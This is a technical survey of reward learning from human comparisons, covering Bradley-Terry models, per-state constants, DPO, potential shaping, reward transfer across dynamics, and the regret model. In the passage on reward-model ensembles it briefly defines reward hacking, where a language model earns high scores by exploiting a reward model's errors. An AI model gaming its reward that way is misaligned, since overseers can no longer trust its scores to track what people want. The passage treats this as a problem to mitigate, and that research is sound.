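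Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noise depends on knowing its exact form and having unlimited data. A frequency of 73.1% means a gap of 1 only if the softmax with β = 1 correctly describes the choices. Large gaps are also hard to measure, because no labeller will answer the same question often enough. With β = 1, the worse option is chosen about once in 8,100 choices at a gap of 9 and once in 59,900 at a gap of 11.

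Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the cardinal information is missing in practice, because real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses. That comparison shows which response was chosen, but not how often people would choose it. Frequencies could also mislead. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. If both preferences are close to 100%, the Bradley–Terry model assigns similar reward gaps to the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice.

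This matters when a developer must choose between two policies, one better on the medical prompt and the other on the style prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only the direction of each preference can always choose correctly. In their proof, two people agree on which response is better in every pair but care about the two prompts to different degrees. Their data are identical, so any such algorithm returns the same policy for both, and that policy is wrong for one of them. The theorem does not cover an ideal softmax chooser with known choice frequencies and the same β for all prompts, because how often that chooser made mistakes on each prompt would reveal which prompt had the larger reward gap between responses.

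Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such values, and reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In a small test, labellers also chose which of two policies they preferred overall, when the policies differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated payments favoured the preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is good evidence that stated payments carry information that single choices lack, although the payments were hypothetical.

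Whitfill and Slocum also make a weaker argument against Bradley–Terry, which is that the payments, pooled over all pairs, form a more peaked distribution than the logistic. The model requires logistic noise on each given pair but doesn't restrict how reward gaps vary between pairs.

Response times could provide the missing information about preference strength without extra effort, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) rank comparisons by speed, separately for each annotator because some people are slower than others. They note that knowing which of two preferences is stronger can, under reasonable assumptions, identify the reward up to scale and a constant. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit using 61–83% of the data.

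### How a formula for the reward can settle what the data leave open

So far each state-action pair has had its own free reward. A formula such as the weighted sum of features mentioned earlier, r(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + θ₂φ₂(s,a) + …, rules out some of the rewards that the data allow. With β = 1, the log odds of two actions are the sum of each weight times the difference in its feature between the actions. A weight has no effect on the data if its feature never differs between the options in a query.

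Zhu and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). The rewards are θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁, which differ by θ₂. Unlimited choices therefore determine θ₂ exactly but never determine θ₁, which appears in both rewards and so acts as the state constant b(s).

Choices in a second state can determine θ₁. Suppose two actions in that state have the features (3,0) and (1,0), and the person chooses the first with log odds of 4. Then 2θ₁ = 4, so θ₁ = 2. The learner can now compare rewards in the first state with rewards in the second, even though the person never chose between options from different states. In general, the choices determine all the weights if the feature differences in the queries span the feature space.

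Rewards in different states can be compared here only by assuming that the same weights apply in every state and that no state adds its own constant to the reward. The choice data cannot be used to test this assumption. If the true reward also included the same bonus for every action in the second state, the data would be the same and the comparison between states would be wrong. Similarly, choices between two responses to the same prompt cannot reveal how the prompt's topic affects the reward, because both responses share that topic.

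If every action in a single state has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, the actions' rewards are again free to take any values. Zhu and colleagues note that the matrix of feature differences then becomes the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that shows which dots have lines between them. If the graph is connected, multiplying this matrix by a change in the weights gives zero only when the change adds the same amount to every weight, which agrees with the argument from paths.

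Neural networks also share parameters between prompts, but nobody can predict which constants they will learn. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions and with enough data, a network fitted to comparisons recovers reward differences. This guarantee holds on average over pairs like those in the training data. If each pair compares responses to the same prompt, the guarantee does not cover reward differences between prompts.

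### Fixing the constant by convention

Because many sets of rewards fit the choices equally well, software needs a rule for reporting one of them. Setting β = 1 fixes the scale. Fang and colleagues list two common conventions for fixing the constant that can be added to every reward. One makes the rewards sum to zero, which turns 102, 101, 100 into 1, 0, −1. The other sets the reward of a reference option to zero. If the lawn is the reference, the same rewards become 2, 1, 0. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward function is unique if the reward of one reference action is known.

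Neither convention adds information about the person. Under the sum-to-zero rule, a prompt with three excellent answers and a prompt with three terrible ones both get an average reward of zero. Under the reference rule, rewards can be compared across states only if the reference is equally good in all of them, as "do nothing" might be in some tasks. Zhu and colleagues make the *weights* sum to zero. In the example with features (1,1) and (1,0), this would set the first weight to −1 whenever the second was 1, whatever the first weight's true value.

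### Where the state constant cancels

In a one-step problem, the missing constant does no harm to the choice of action. Adding b(s) to every reward in a state leaves the best action the best. The same is true of a policy that acts at random. If states occur with probabilities ρ(s), which the agent cannot influence, then the average reward of policy π changes from

sum over s of ρ(s) × (sum over a of π(a|s) r(s,a))

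to the same expression plus the sum of ρ(s)b(s), because the probabilities π(a|s) in each state add up to 1. The extra term is the same for every policy. Whitfill and Slocum prove the converse as well: multiplying all rewards by one positive number and adding a constant for each prompt are the *only* changes that leave the ranking of all policies the same. These are exactly the changes that softmax choices with a common, unknown β fail to detect. Ideal choices within each state therefore contain all the information needed to rank policies in a one-step problem. When actions lead to further states, b(s) can change which policy is best.

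*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method for training language models on choices without fitting a separate reward function, relies on this cancellation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. With τ as the weight of the penalty, the best policy has the form derived earlier for a person with a default:

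π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) / Z(s).

Here Z(s) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which is far too many to add up. Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = τ ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + τ ln Z(s).

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is a state constant. In the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 it cancels, which leaves

P(1 over 2) = logistic function of (τ ln[π(a₁|s)/π_ref(a₁|s)] − τ ln[π(a₂|s)/π_ref(a₂|s)]).

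Everything on the right is a probability that the language model can compute. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with no reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO loses no generality under mild assumptions, because every class of rewards that differ only by a constant that depends on the prompt contains one that DPO can represent.

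At the junction, with τ = 1 and a reference policy that picks each move equally often, the best policy takes the pavement, lane and lawn with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The rewards implied by DPO are ln(0.665 × 3) = 0.69 for the pavement, −0.31 for the lane and −1.31 for the lawn. Adjacent rewards differ by 1, as they should. Original rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three numbers, so DPO has its own convention for setting the additive constant.

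### Where the state constant does harm

Comparing scores from different prompts causes problems. A developer might keep the highest-scoring thousand answers in a dataset for further training, or have a chatbot decline to answer whenever its best score is below some threshold. Both uses depend on b(s), and the resulting errors can be large. With DPO's implied rewards, for example, if all possible answers to a prompt are equally excellent, nothing in training pushes the policy away from the reference policy, so every answer scores zero. Average scores are safe for comparing two chatbots on the same prompts, since the constants cancel, but not for comparing one chatbot's performance on medical and legal questions.

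The constant can also cause problems within one prompt when the scores of several reward models are combined. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined the scores of five reward models to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. One cautious rule gives each answer its lowest score. Suppose three models score answers A and B as (1, 0), (2, 1) and (−10, −9). Two models prefer A, but the lowest scores are −10 for A and −9 for B, so B wins. The third model decides the result only because its arbitrary constant is low. The mean still favours A, because the constants shift both answers' means by the same amount.

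Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. This pulls the scores towards (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The minimum across the three models is then −0.5 for both answers, a tie that reflects the models' disagreement. The penalty makes rewards comparable between models on the same prompt, but not between prompts. It is unnecessary for models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, because those labels fix the constant.

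### Comparing answers to different prompts

The direct way to learn about b(s) is to ask people to compare state-action pairs from different states. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons for language models, but their aim was to get more accurate labels. One model's answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a noisy labeller often picks the wrong one. If the answers' rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a softmax labeller with β = 1 gets 67.5% of random pairs right, compared with 77.8% if the standard deviation is 2. Pairs from different prompts tend to have larger reward gaps, because prompts also differ in how good their answers are on average. Sun and colleagues prove that mixing prompts raises the expected share of correct labels under fairly general conditions.

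The experiments used six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A "golden" reward model labelled 40,000 pairs of answers with softmax noise. Reward models trained on these labels then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the golden model scored the picks. The trained models did better when the two answers in each training pair came from different prompts than when they came from the same prompt.

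To find out why, the researchers generated ten answers per prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked answers and the other pairing the best and worst. With the middle-ranked answers, training on same-prompt pairs often produced reward models that gave no useful guidance, and mixing prompts helped a great deal. Mixing prompts made little difference with the best and worst answers. Ordinary random pairs had reward gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the middle-ranked dataset is the more realistic one.

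The improvement came from better labels. The test could not show whether the reward models had learned the constants b(s), because picking the best of 500 answers to one prompt gives the same result for any b(s). Choosing pairs also involves a trade-off, since a wide gap in reward makes the order easy to label but the size of the gap hard to estimate. Sun and colleagues draw the point about size from their theory, which implies that it is better to compare options with fairly similar rewards.

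A larger doubt arises because the experiments used the golden model as the labeller instead of people. The model scores every answer, so it can compare a reply about a late assignment with one about the South African president as easily as two replies to the same question. If its developers trained it only on same-prompt comparisons, the constant included in its scores for each prompt is arbitrary, and the cross-prompt labels reflect those constants. People might find cross-prompt comparisons much harder, or might judge which question matters more instead of which answer is better. Either problem would weaken the advantage of using these comparisons.

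## When do the choices determine the best policy over many steps?

Suppose here that the person compares immediate rewards r(s,a) by the softmax rule with β = 1 and ignores where each action leads. In a one-step problem, the missing constant b(s) does not affect the best policy because the agent cannot influence which state it faces. Over several steps, the agent's actions affect which states it reaches. The robot's first move determines whether it ends up at the locked gate or the customer's door, and a chatbot that asks what a vague question meant will see a different next message from one that guesses. To plan, the agent has to compare rewards across states, and choices within each state do not provide that comparison.

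### A first move that depends on the state constants

An example task has three states and no discounting. From s₀, Left leads to s₁ and Right leads to s₂, and neither move earns a reward. The agent then takes one more action and the task ends. The two actions in s₁ give rewards of 1 and 0, and the two in s₂ give rewards of 3 and 2. The best plan is to go Right and then take the better action, for a total reward of 3.

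Now add 5 to both rewards in s₁, so that they become 6 and 5. The best plan is now to go Left.

| | s₁ pays 1 or 0 | s₁ pays 6 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left over Right in s₀ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Better action over worse in s₁ | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Better action over worse in s₂ | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Best total after Left | 1 | 6 |
| Best total after Right | 3 | 3 |
| Best action in s₂ over best action in s₁ | 0.881 | 0.047 |

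Every within-state probability is the same in both columns, so whether to go Left or Right can't be determined from such answers, however many there are. Making the scores in each state sum to zero doesn't help, because Left and Right then tie.

The last row shows that one comparison across states is enough to tell the two rewards apart. The learner doesn't need to compare s₀ with another state, because every route passes through s₀ exactly once, so its constant affects all routes equally.

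In general, adding b(s) changes a policy's expected total by the expected discounted sum of b(s) over the states it visits. If this sum is the same for every policy, the best policy stays the same. For example, adding 5 in both s₁ and s₂ wouldn't change the best policy, since the agent visits one or the other whatever it does.

### What comparisons across states leave open

Once comparisons connect all the states, the choices determine the rewards up to a constant c added to every state-action pair, and up to scale if the learner doesn't know β. The scale never affects which policy is best. The constant affects it only if the agent can influence how long the task lasts. Otherwise, c adds the same amount to every policy's value, which is c/(1 − γ) in an endless discounted task and cT in a task of exactly T undiscounted steps.

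In tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, however, the constant can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues describe a grid where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. If the learned reward is 2 points too high everywhere, each step has a reward of +1 and the best policy avoids the goal. With γ = 0.9 and a goal three steps away, going straight there is worth −2.71 under the true reward and wandering forever is worth −10. Under the shifted reward, the values are 2.71 and 10. The softmax rule gives each of any two steps a probability of 1/2 under both rewards, so the choices can't reveal the error.

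Longer clips of equal length have the same problem, because the constant adds the same amount to each. Knox and colleagues report that, with both simulated and human answers, models fitted to summed rewards performed "catastrophically poorly" in grid tasks of variable length without a workaround. They suggest this may partly explain why researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

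Comparing clips of different lengths removes the ambiguity. A clip that ends early can also remove it if the learner counts the time after the end as steps with zero reward. Suppose one two-step clip shows the robot reaching the goal after its first step, and another shows it still on its way after two. Under the true reward, their totals are −1 and −2, so the person picks the first clip with probability 0.731. Under the shifted reward, the totals are 1 and 2, and the probability is 0.269.

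One-step comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor γ. The total reward of a single state-action pair is r(s,a) whatever the value of γ, but the best policy can still depend on γ. Suppose the agent can take 1 point now or wait one step and take 2. Waiting is worth 1.8 points at γ = 0.9 and 0.8 points at γ = 0.4, so the agent should wait only in the first case. The person picks the 2-point action over the 1-point action with probability 0.731 in both cases.

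Choices between two-step clips could reveal the discount factor γ if the person discounts rewards in the way the agent should. Given one clip with rewards of 1 then 0 and another with rewards of 0 then 2, that person would pick the second with probability 0.690 at γ = 0.9 and 0.450 at γ = 0.4. Knox and colleagues point out that the most prominent applications to language models use one-step options, and choices between these don't depend on γ. This doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but a developer who wants to train it over a whole conversation has to choose γ some other way.

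### People who make no mistakes, and gambles

The problems with the constant and the discount factor arise even with softmax noise. Knox and colleagues also prove, with two counterexamples, that choices can fail to determine the best policy when the person always picks the option with the higher reward.

The first has no chance events. An agent can end a task at once for −10 points, or take a detour of two steps before it ends. If each step of the detour costs 4 points, the detour is better (−8 against −10). If each costs 6, it is worse (−12 against −10). In one-step comparisons, a person who makes no mistakes prefers either step of the detour to ending at once in both cases, so the answers are identical. (The numbers here are illustrative, but fit the construction in the proof.)

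A softmax chooser's choices would reveal whether the gap between the two rewards was 6 or 4, but the gap alone doesn't determine the best policy. Rewards of −7 and −13 have the same gap as −4 and −10, but with −7 and −13 the detour is worse, totaling −14 against −13 for the alternative.

The second counterexample is a gamble. A safe action earns 0 points. A risky action wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, so it earns 0.5 points on average and is the better choice. If the prize is 9 points instead, the risky action averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. With either prize, a person who is shown the outcomes prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their ranking of the outcomes does not determine the best action.

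The result changes if the person judges the action rather than its observed outcome. The pair (s₀, gamble) then has the average reward, which is 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the prize, so the person's preference between the gamble and the safe action reverses when the prize changes. Softmax noise makes it easy to see the difference between asking about actions and asking about outcomes.

| Choice, β = 1 | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 |
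|---|---|---|
| Outcome: winning over playing safe | 0.99998 | 0.99988 |
| Outcome: playing safe over losing | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| Action: gamble over playing safe | 0.622 | 0.378 |

In theory, a softmax chooser who judges outcomes also reveals the prize, but the learner would need tens of thousands of answers to detect the difference in the first row. A hundred would be plenty for the third row.

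The worst arrangement is to show people outcomes but record only the actions. People then choose the gamble over the safe action about half the time whether the prize is 11 or 9, so the learner estimates that the two actions are equally good. Such data can even favour the worse policy. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives an example with a sure reward of 1, a sure reward of 2, and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. A policy that nearly always gambles and occasionally takes the sure 2 has a slightly higher expected reward than one that always takes the sure 1. But the gamble usually pays nothing, so a softmax chooser who sees one outcome of each policy prefers the worse policy about 59% of the time. Showing people batches of outcomes can correct this, because the luck averages out.

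To judge the action, a person must know the odds. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the action or its result, and that training and interface design influence which they judge. For example, a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket is likely to make people judge the result. Knox and colleagues use their counterexamples to argue for a model in which people compare regret instead of summed reward.

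### Potential shaping

Some changes to the reward are safe over any number of steps. The best-known are *potential shaping*. Assign each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For a reward that depends only on s and a, Φ(s′) stands for its average over the possible next states.

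The intermediate potentials cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so every policy's value changes by the same amount.

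If the task can end, the potential of every end state must be zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Otherwise the agent could gain by ending in one place instead of another, or by ending sooner. In an endless task, adding the constant c to every reward is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it doesn't change the best policy. If the task can end, that potential is not zero at the end states, so adding c can change the best policy.

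In the three-state task, the harmful change added 5 to the rewards in s₁. Setting Φ(s₁) = −5 and every other potential to zero makes the same change but also lowers the reward for going Left from 0 to −5. The best total from going Left is then −5 + 6 = 1, as it was originally, and Right is still best.

Within-state comparisons of immediate reward can reveal the harmless change but not the harmful one. The harmless change would lower the probability that the person picks Left over Right from 0.5 to 0.007, whereas the harmful change does not change the reward for going Left.

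Shaping also gives the agent no net gain from repeatedly returning to the same state. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms with potentials 0 and 10, and γ = 0.9. Entering the second room adds 9 points and leaving it subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so a round trip adds nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the stronger claim that no step in a cycle earns a shaping reward. Single steps can earn one, but the discounted sum is the same for every policy. If every action in the second room instead earned a bonus of 9, which could not be detected from within-state choices, the robot would earn it again on each visit.

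Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies whatever the dynamics. They also proved that if nothing is known about the dynamics or the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve them, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, in a known environment, two reward functions r(s,a) rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. If only the best policy matters, the reward function can change in more ways. For example, lowering the worse reward in s₁ from 0 to −100 doesn't change the best policy. But Skalse and colleagues recommend caution about such changes, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, and the reward function then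 still needs to rank the other policies correctly.

### Single pairs, fragments and complete trajectories

The table uses these results to compare the kinds of question a developer could ask. It assumes unlimited answers, and every row except the last also assumes softmax noise with a known β. The rows on fragments and complete trajectories come from theorems by Skalse and colleagues, who take the discount factor as given.

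| What the person compares | What stays unknown | Do the answers determine the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions within each state | a constant for each state | in one-step problems |
| Single pairs across connected states | one constant for all pairs | if the agent cannot affect the task's length and γ is known |
| Fragments of every length, including the empty one | nothing about transitions that can occur | yes |
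| Complete trajectories from the starting states | potential shaping with one potential shared by all starting states; rewards the agent can never reach | yes |
| Fragments of every length, without noise | the scale at least, and in some tasks everything except the order and the zero point | not always |

The result for complete trajectories follows from comparing trajectories that begin the same way. If two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities, the totals they give to complete trajectories differ by a constant, so the gap between any two trajectories' totals is the same under both functions. When two trajectories follow the same route to a state s and separate there, the shared route contributes nothing to this gap, so the gap between their continuations is also the same. The totals that the two functions give to a continuation from s can therefore differ only by an amount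 that depends on s alone, which is the potential Φ(s).

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) conclude in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that softmax comparisons of complete trajectories determine the best policy, provided that the person sees everything that happens. This is because the best policy depends on the reward function only through the total rewards of complete trajectories, and adding the same constant to every total doesn't change which policy is best. If the person compares only trajectories that begin in the same state, the potentials of the starting states can differ, but this doesn't affect the best policy because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

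Choices between complete trajectories avoid the problem with tasks of variable length, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes the total for long trajectories more than for short ones, and so affects the choices. The learner also doesn't need to find links between states. In the three-state task, a person's choices between "Left, then the best action" and "Right, then the best action" show directly which plan is better.

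However, complete trajectories can be long. Judging a whole conversation takes more time than judging one reply, and the choice doesn't show which part of the conversation led to it. Fragments are shorter, but the clips that Christiano and colleagues used are closer to the equal-length case, where the choices don't determine the constant.

### Rewards learned under other dynamics

Developers often train an agent in a simulator and then use it in the real world, or change the robot after learning the reward. Potential shaping can then change which policy is best. In the three-state task, comparisons of complete trajectories cannot rule out the shaped reward that gives −5 for Left, 0 for Right, 6 or 5 in s₁ and 3 or 2 in s₂. Suppose Left now leads to s₂ and Right leads to s₁. Under the true reward, the best policy is to go Left, for a total of 3. Under the shaped reward, Left totals −5 + 3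 = −2 and Right totals 0 + 6 = 6, so the agent goes Right and gets a true total of 1.

The shaped reward fails because its penalty on Left compensates for the inflated rewards in s₁, but Left no longer leads to s₁. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes this argument for deterministic dynamics in general. A shaped reward r(s,a) contains the potential of the state that the action originally led to, so if the action now leads elsewhere, the potentials no longer cancel.

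Changing the discount factor causes a similar failure. Setting Φ(s₁) = 5 instead gives Left a reward of 5 and the actions in s₁ rewards of −4 and −5, which does not change the best policy without discounting. With γ = 0.5 and the original destinations, Left appears to be worth 3 when its true value is 0.5, so it wrongly looks better than Right, which is worth 1.5 in both cases.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that demonstrations also leave potential shaping undetermined, however rich the data. Fu and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from demonstrations transfer to new dynamics. In random tasks with 16 states and four actions, a reward learned as a function of state and action was a shaped version of the true reward. After the dynamics changed, an agent trained on it did only marginally better than one acting at random. A reward learned as a function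 of the state alone matched the true reward, which also depended only on the state, and still led to the best policy.

Another test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had been trained to run and then had two of its legs disabled. An agent that optimized the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The other methods failed to move the ant forward. This is good evidence that shaping matters in practice, but a state-only reward does not suit choices between actions. It makes the pavement, lane and lawn equally good at the junction, so a person who followed it would pick among them at random.

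Knowing the best policy in one environment is not enough for transfer to arbitrary dynamics. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved that the learner must know the reward up to an additive constant. They studied endless tasks with discounting, where adding a constant to the reward does not change the best policy. Comparisons of single pairs across connected states determine the reward up to such a constant, so they can be better than complete trajectories for transfer, even though they are worse for a task of variable length. In the three-state task, asking the person to compare Left with Right as single moves would rule out the shaped reward that failed after the swap.

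This advantage depends on r(s,a) staying the same when the dynamics change, which it may not. Someone who judges the action of taking the gamble with a prize of 11 gives it a reward of 0.5, which already includes the even odds. If the chance of winning falls to 40%, the gamble loses 1.6 points on average, but the learned reward still favours it. With a reward that depends on the outcome, r(s,a,s′), the gamble's expected reward would change with the odds.

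Rewards of that kind can also fail if the data determine only their averages over outcomes. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal chances. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 11 and −9. If A becomes 90% likely, the averages are 1 and 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics have changed, the new average could be any number. Comparisons of fragments that show the outcomes avoid this problem for outcomes that occurred under the old dynamics, but they provide no information about a transition that was impossible before.

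Another approach is to collect data under several sets of dynamics. The penalty on Left offsets the rewards in s₁ only while Left leads there, so data from before and after the swap would reveal it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition under which a reward that fits experts in two environments will work in a particular third one, possibly with a different discount factor. That condition is easier to satisfy than the one for knowing the reward up to a constant.

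The two environments also need to differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task with two states in which the actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. A learner with perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour could recover the reward up to a constant. But the negative of the true reward fits that behaviour almost as well, so a finite set of demonstrations might not distinguish the two. In a third environment, where the actions matter, an agent trained on the negative reward performs very badly.

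If demonstrations are hard to collect, the learner should therefore choose the environments carefully. The algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests demonstrations under the dynamics that would add the most information. In experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. These experiments used demonstrations, but a developer could select the situations for comparison queries on the same principle.

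## Do people compare immediate reward or what an action leads to?

Someone who watches a robot turn onto a pavement may know that the gate at the far end is locked. If they rate the move lower for that reason, they are judging what the action leads to, and a learner that assumes they are comparing immediate rewards may infer the wrong reward function from their choices. The softmax rule allows either kind of comparison, because any score can go inside the exponential.

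### Four scores for the same choice

Most simply, people might compare the immediate reward r(s,a), or its sum when the options are segments of several steps. A person who looks ahead might compare Q-values, which add the best total reward available afterwards. They might instead compare optimal advantages, the negative of regret, which measure how far each action falls short of the best one in its state. Or they might compare the reward plus their own estimate of what follows, which may be wrong. In the last row of the table, the person mistakenly believes that the gate is open and that the pavement also leads to the customer's door.

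| Score inside the softmax (β = 1) | Pavement | Lane | Pavement over lane | Lane over handing over the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.018 |
| Q-function | 2 | 5.5 | 0.029 | 0.622 |
| Optimal advantage | −3.5 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.500 |
| Reward plus own estimate | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.731 | 0.622 |

The Q-function and the advantage give the same choice probabilities for two moves at the junction, because they differ only by V*(s), which cancels. The probabilities can differ when the options belong to different states. Taking the lane has a Q-value of 5.5 and handing over the parcel at the door has a Q-value of 5, so the lane is slightly more likely to be chosen under the Q-function. Each is the best move in its own state, so both advantages are 0 and each option has a probability of 1/2 under the advantage.

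For a segment with no chance events and no discounting, the regrets of the individual steps add up to

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

Suppose each step on a grid gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One segment moves two steps towards the goal and another moves two steps away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so a person who compares sums is indifferent. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so a person who compares regret picks the first segment with probability 0.982.

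If two segments start in the same state and both run until the task ends, the start values cancel and the end values are zero, so summed reward and regret predict the same choices. The difference between them therefore matters for single moves and short segments, which are the easiest to ask about.

### The regret model

Knox and colleagues argue for regret over summed reward by comparing two driving segments. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the second, a car escapes a crash by scraping along the wall. The first segment has the higher summed reward, but they suspect most people would prefer the second.

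They also proved that choices based on regret determine the set of optimal policies. The theorem assumes that people pick the segment with the lower regret more than half the time, and pick each equally often when the regrets are equal. Their choices can otherwise have any form of noise, or none. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and sees unlimited choices between all pairs of segments of some fixed length, which may be a single step.

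1. A reward function and discount factor that fit the data perfectly must rank all the segments by regret in the same order as the person does.
2. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. Every state has at least one optimal action, so the segments at the top of the ranking are exactly those that contain only optimal actions.
3. The top segments therefore reveal all the optimal actions in every state. A policy is optimal if and only if it uses only these actions, so the fitted reward and the person's reward have the same optimal policies.

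This holds even without noise, in tasks of variable length, and when the discount factor is unknown. Choices based on immediate reward can fail in each of these cases. In the three-state task, a person who compares regret picks Right with probability 0.881 when s₁ gives a reward of 1 or 0, and with probability 0.047 when it gives a reward of 6 or 5, rather than choosing Left and Right with equal probability. Their choices reveal the result of planning they have already done.

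The theorem therefore assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely to hold when people have less expertise. If a person is wrong about the best plan, the learner can make the same mistake. The theorem also guarantees only that the learned reward preserves the set of optimal policies in the original environment, so it may fail when the dynamics change.

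The regret model also implies, unusually, that people ignore luck. In the gamble with a prize of 11 and a loss of 10, gambling is the optimal action, so someone who followed regret exactly would be indifferent between a segment in which the gamble won and one in which it lost, and would tend to prefer either to playing safe. A variant called *change in expected return* accounts for luck by applying the formula above even when chance events occur, so under it the person prefers winning to losing.

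### What people preferred in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues tested the models on human choices. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them to drive a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either event ended the trip. Each move cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The participants then compared pairs of segments, most three moves long. The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad moves but would struggle to find the best move from most cells, which makes it a fairly demanding test of the regret model.

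They excluded 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 others who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 choices. The table gives each model's average loss on choices held out from fitting. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss per choice |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
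| Summed reward | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate weights for start value, summed reward and end value | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, but neither predicted them very well. A loss of 0.573 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.56 for the answer the person gave, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because people could answer "same", and no model can have a loss below 0.693 on those answers.

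When the weight on summed reward is scaled to 1, the last model's fitted weights are 0.94 on the end state's value and −0.53 on the start state's value. Under regret these weights would be 1 and −1, and under summed reward alone they would both be 0. People therefore cared about where a segment ended almost as much as about what it earned, but they corrected for where it began only about half as much as regret requires. This is strong evidence that people looked ahead, but weaker evidence for regret in particular, because a score that ignored the start state would be about equally far from the fitted weights.

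The researchers fitted a reward function under each model and scored the best policy for it on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal behaviour. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to scores above 0.9, and the regret model's scores were usually slightly higher. With between about 18 and 90 choices, the regret model led to scores above 0.9 more often.

The gap was much larger when the researchers used only their first batch of data, with the summed-reward model scoring −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. This is weak evidence about how people choose, because the first batch had no pairs in which one segment ended early, and the summed-reward model's constant can't be determined without them. When the researchers removed only those pairs from the full data, the summed-reward model again scored −12.7.

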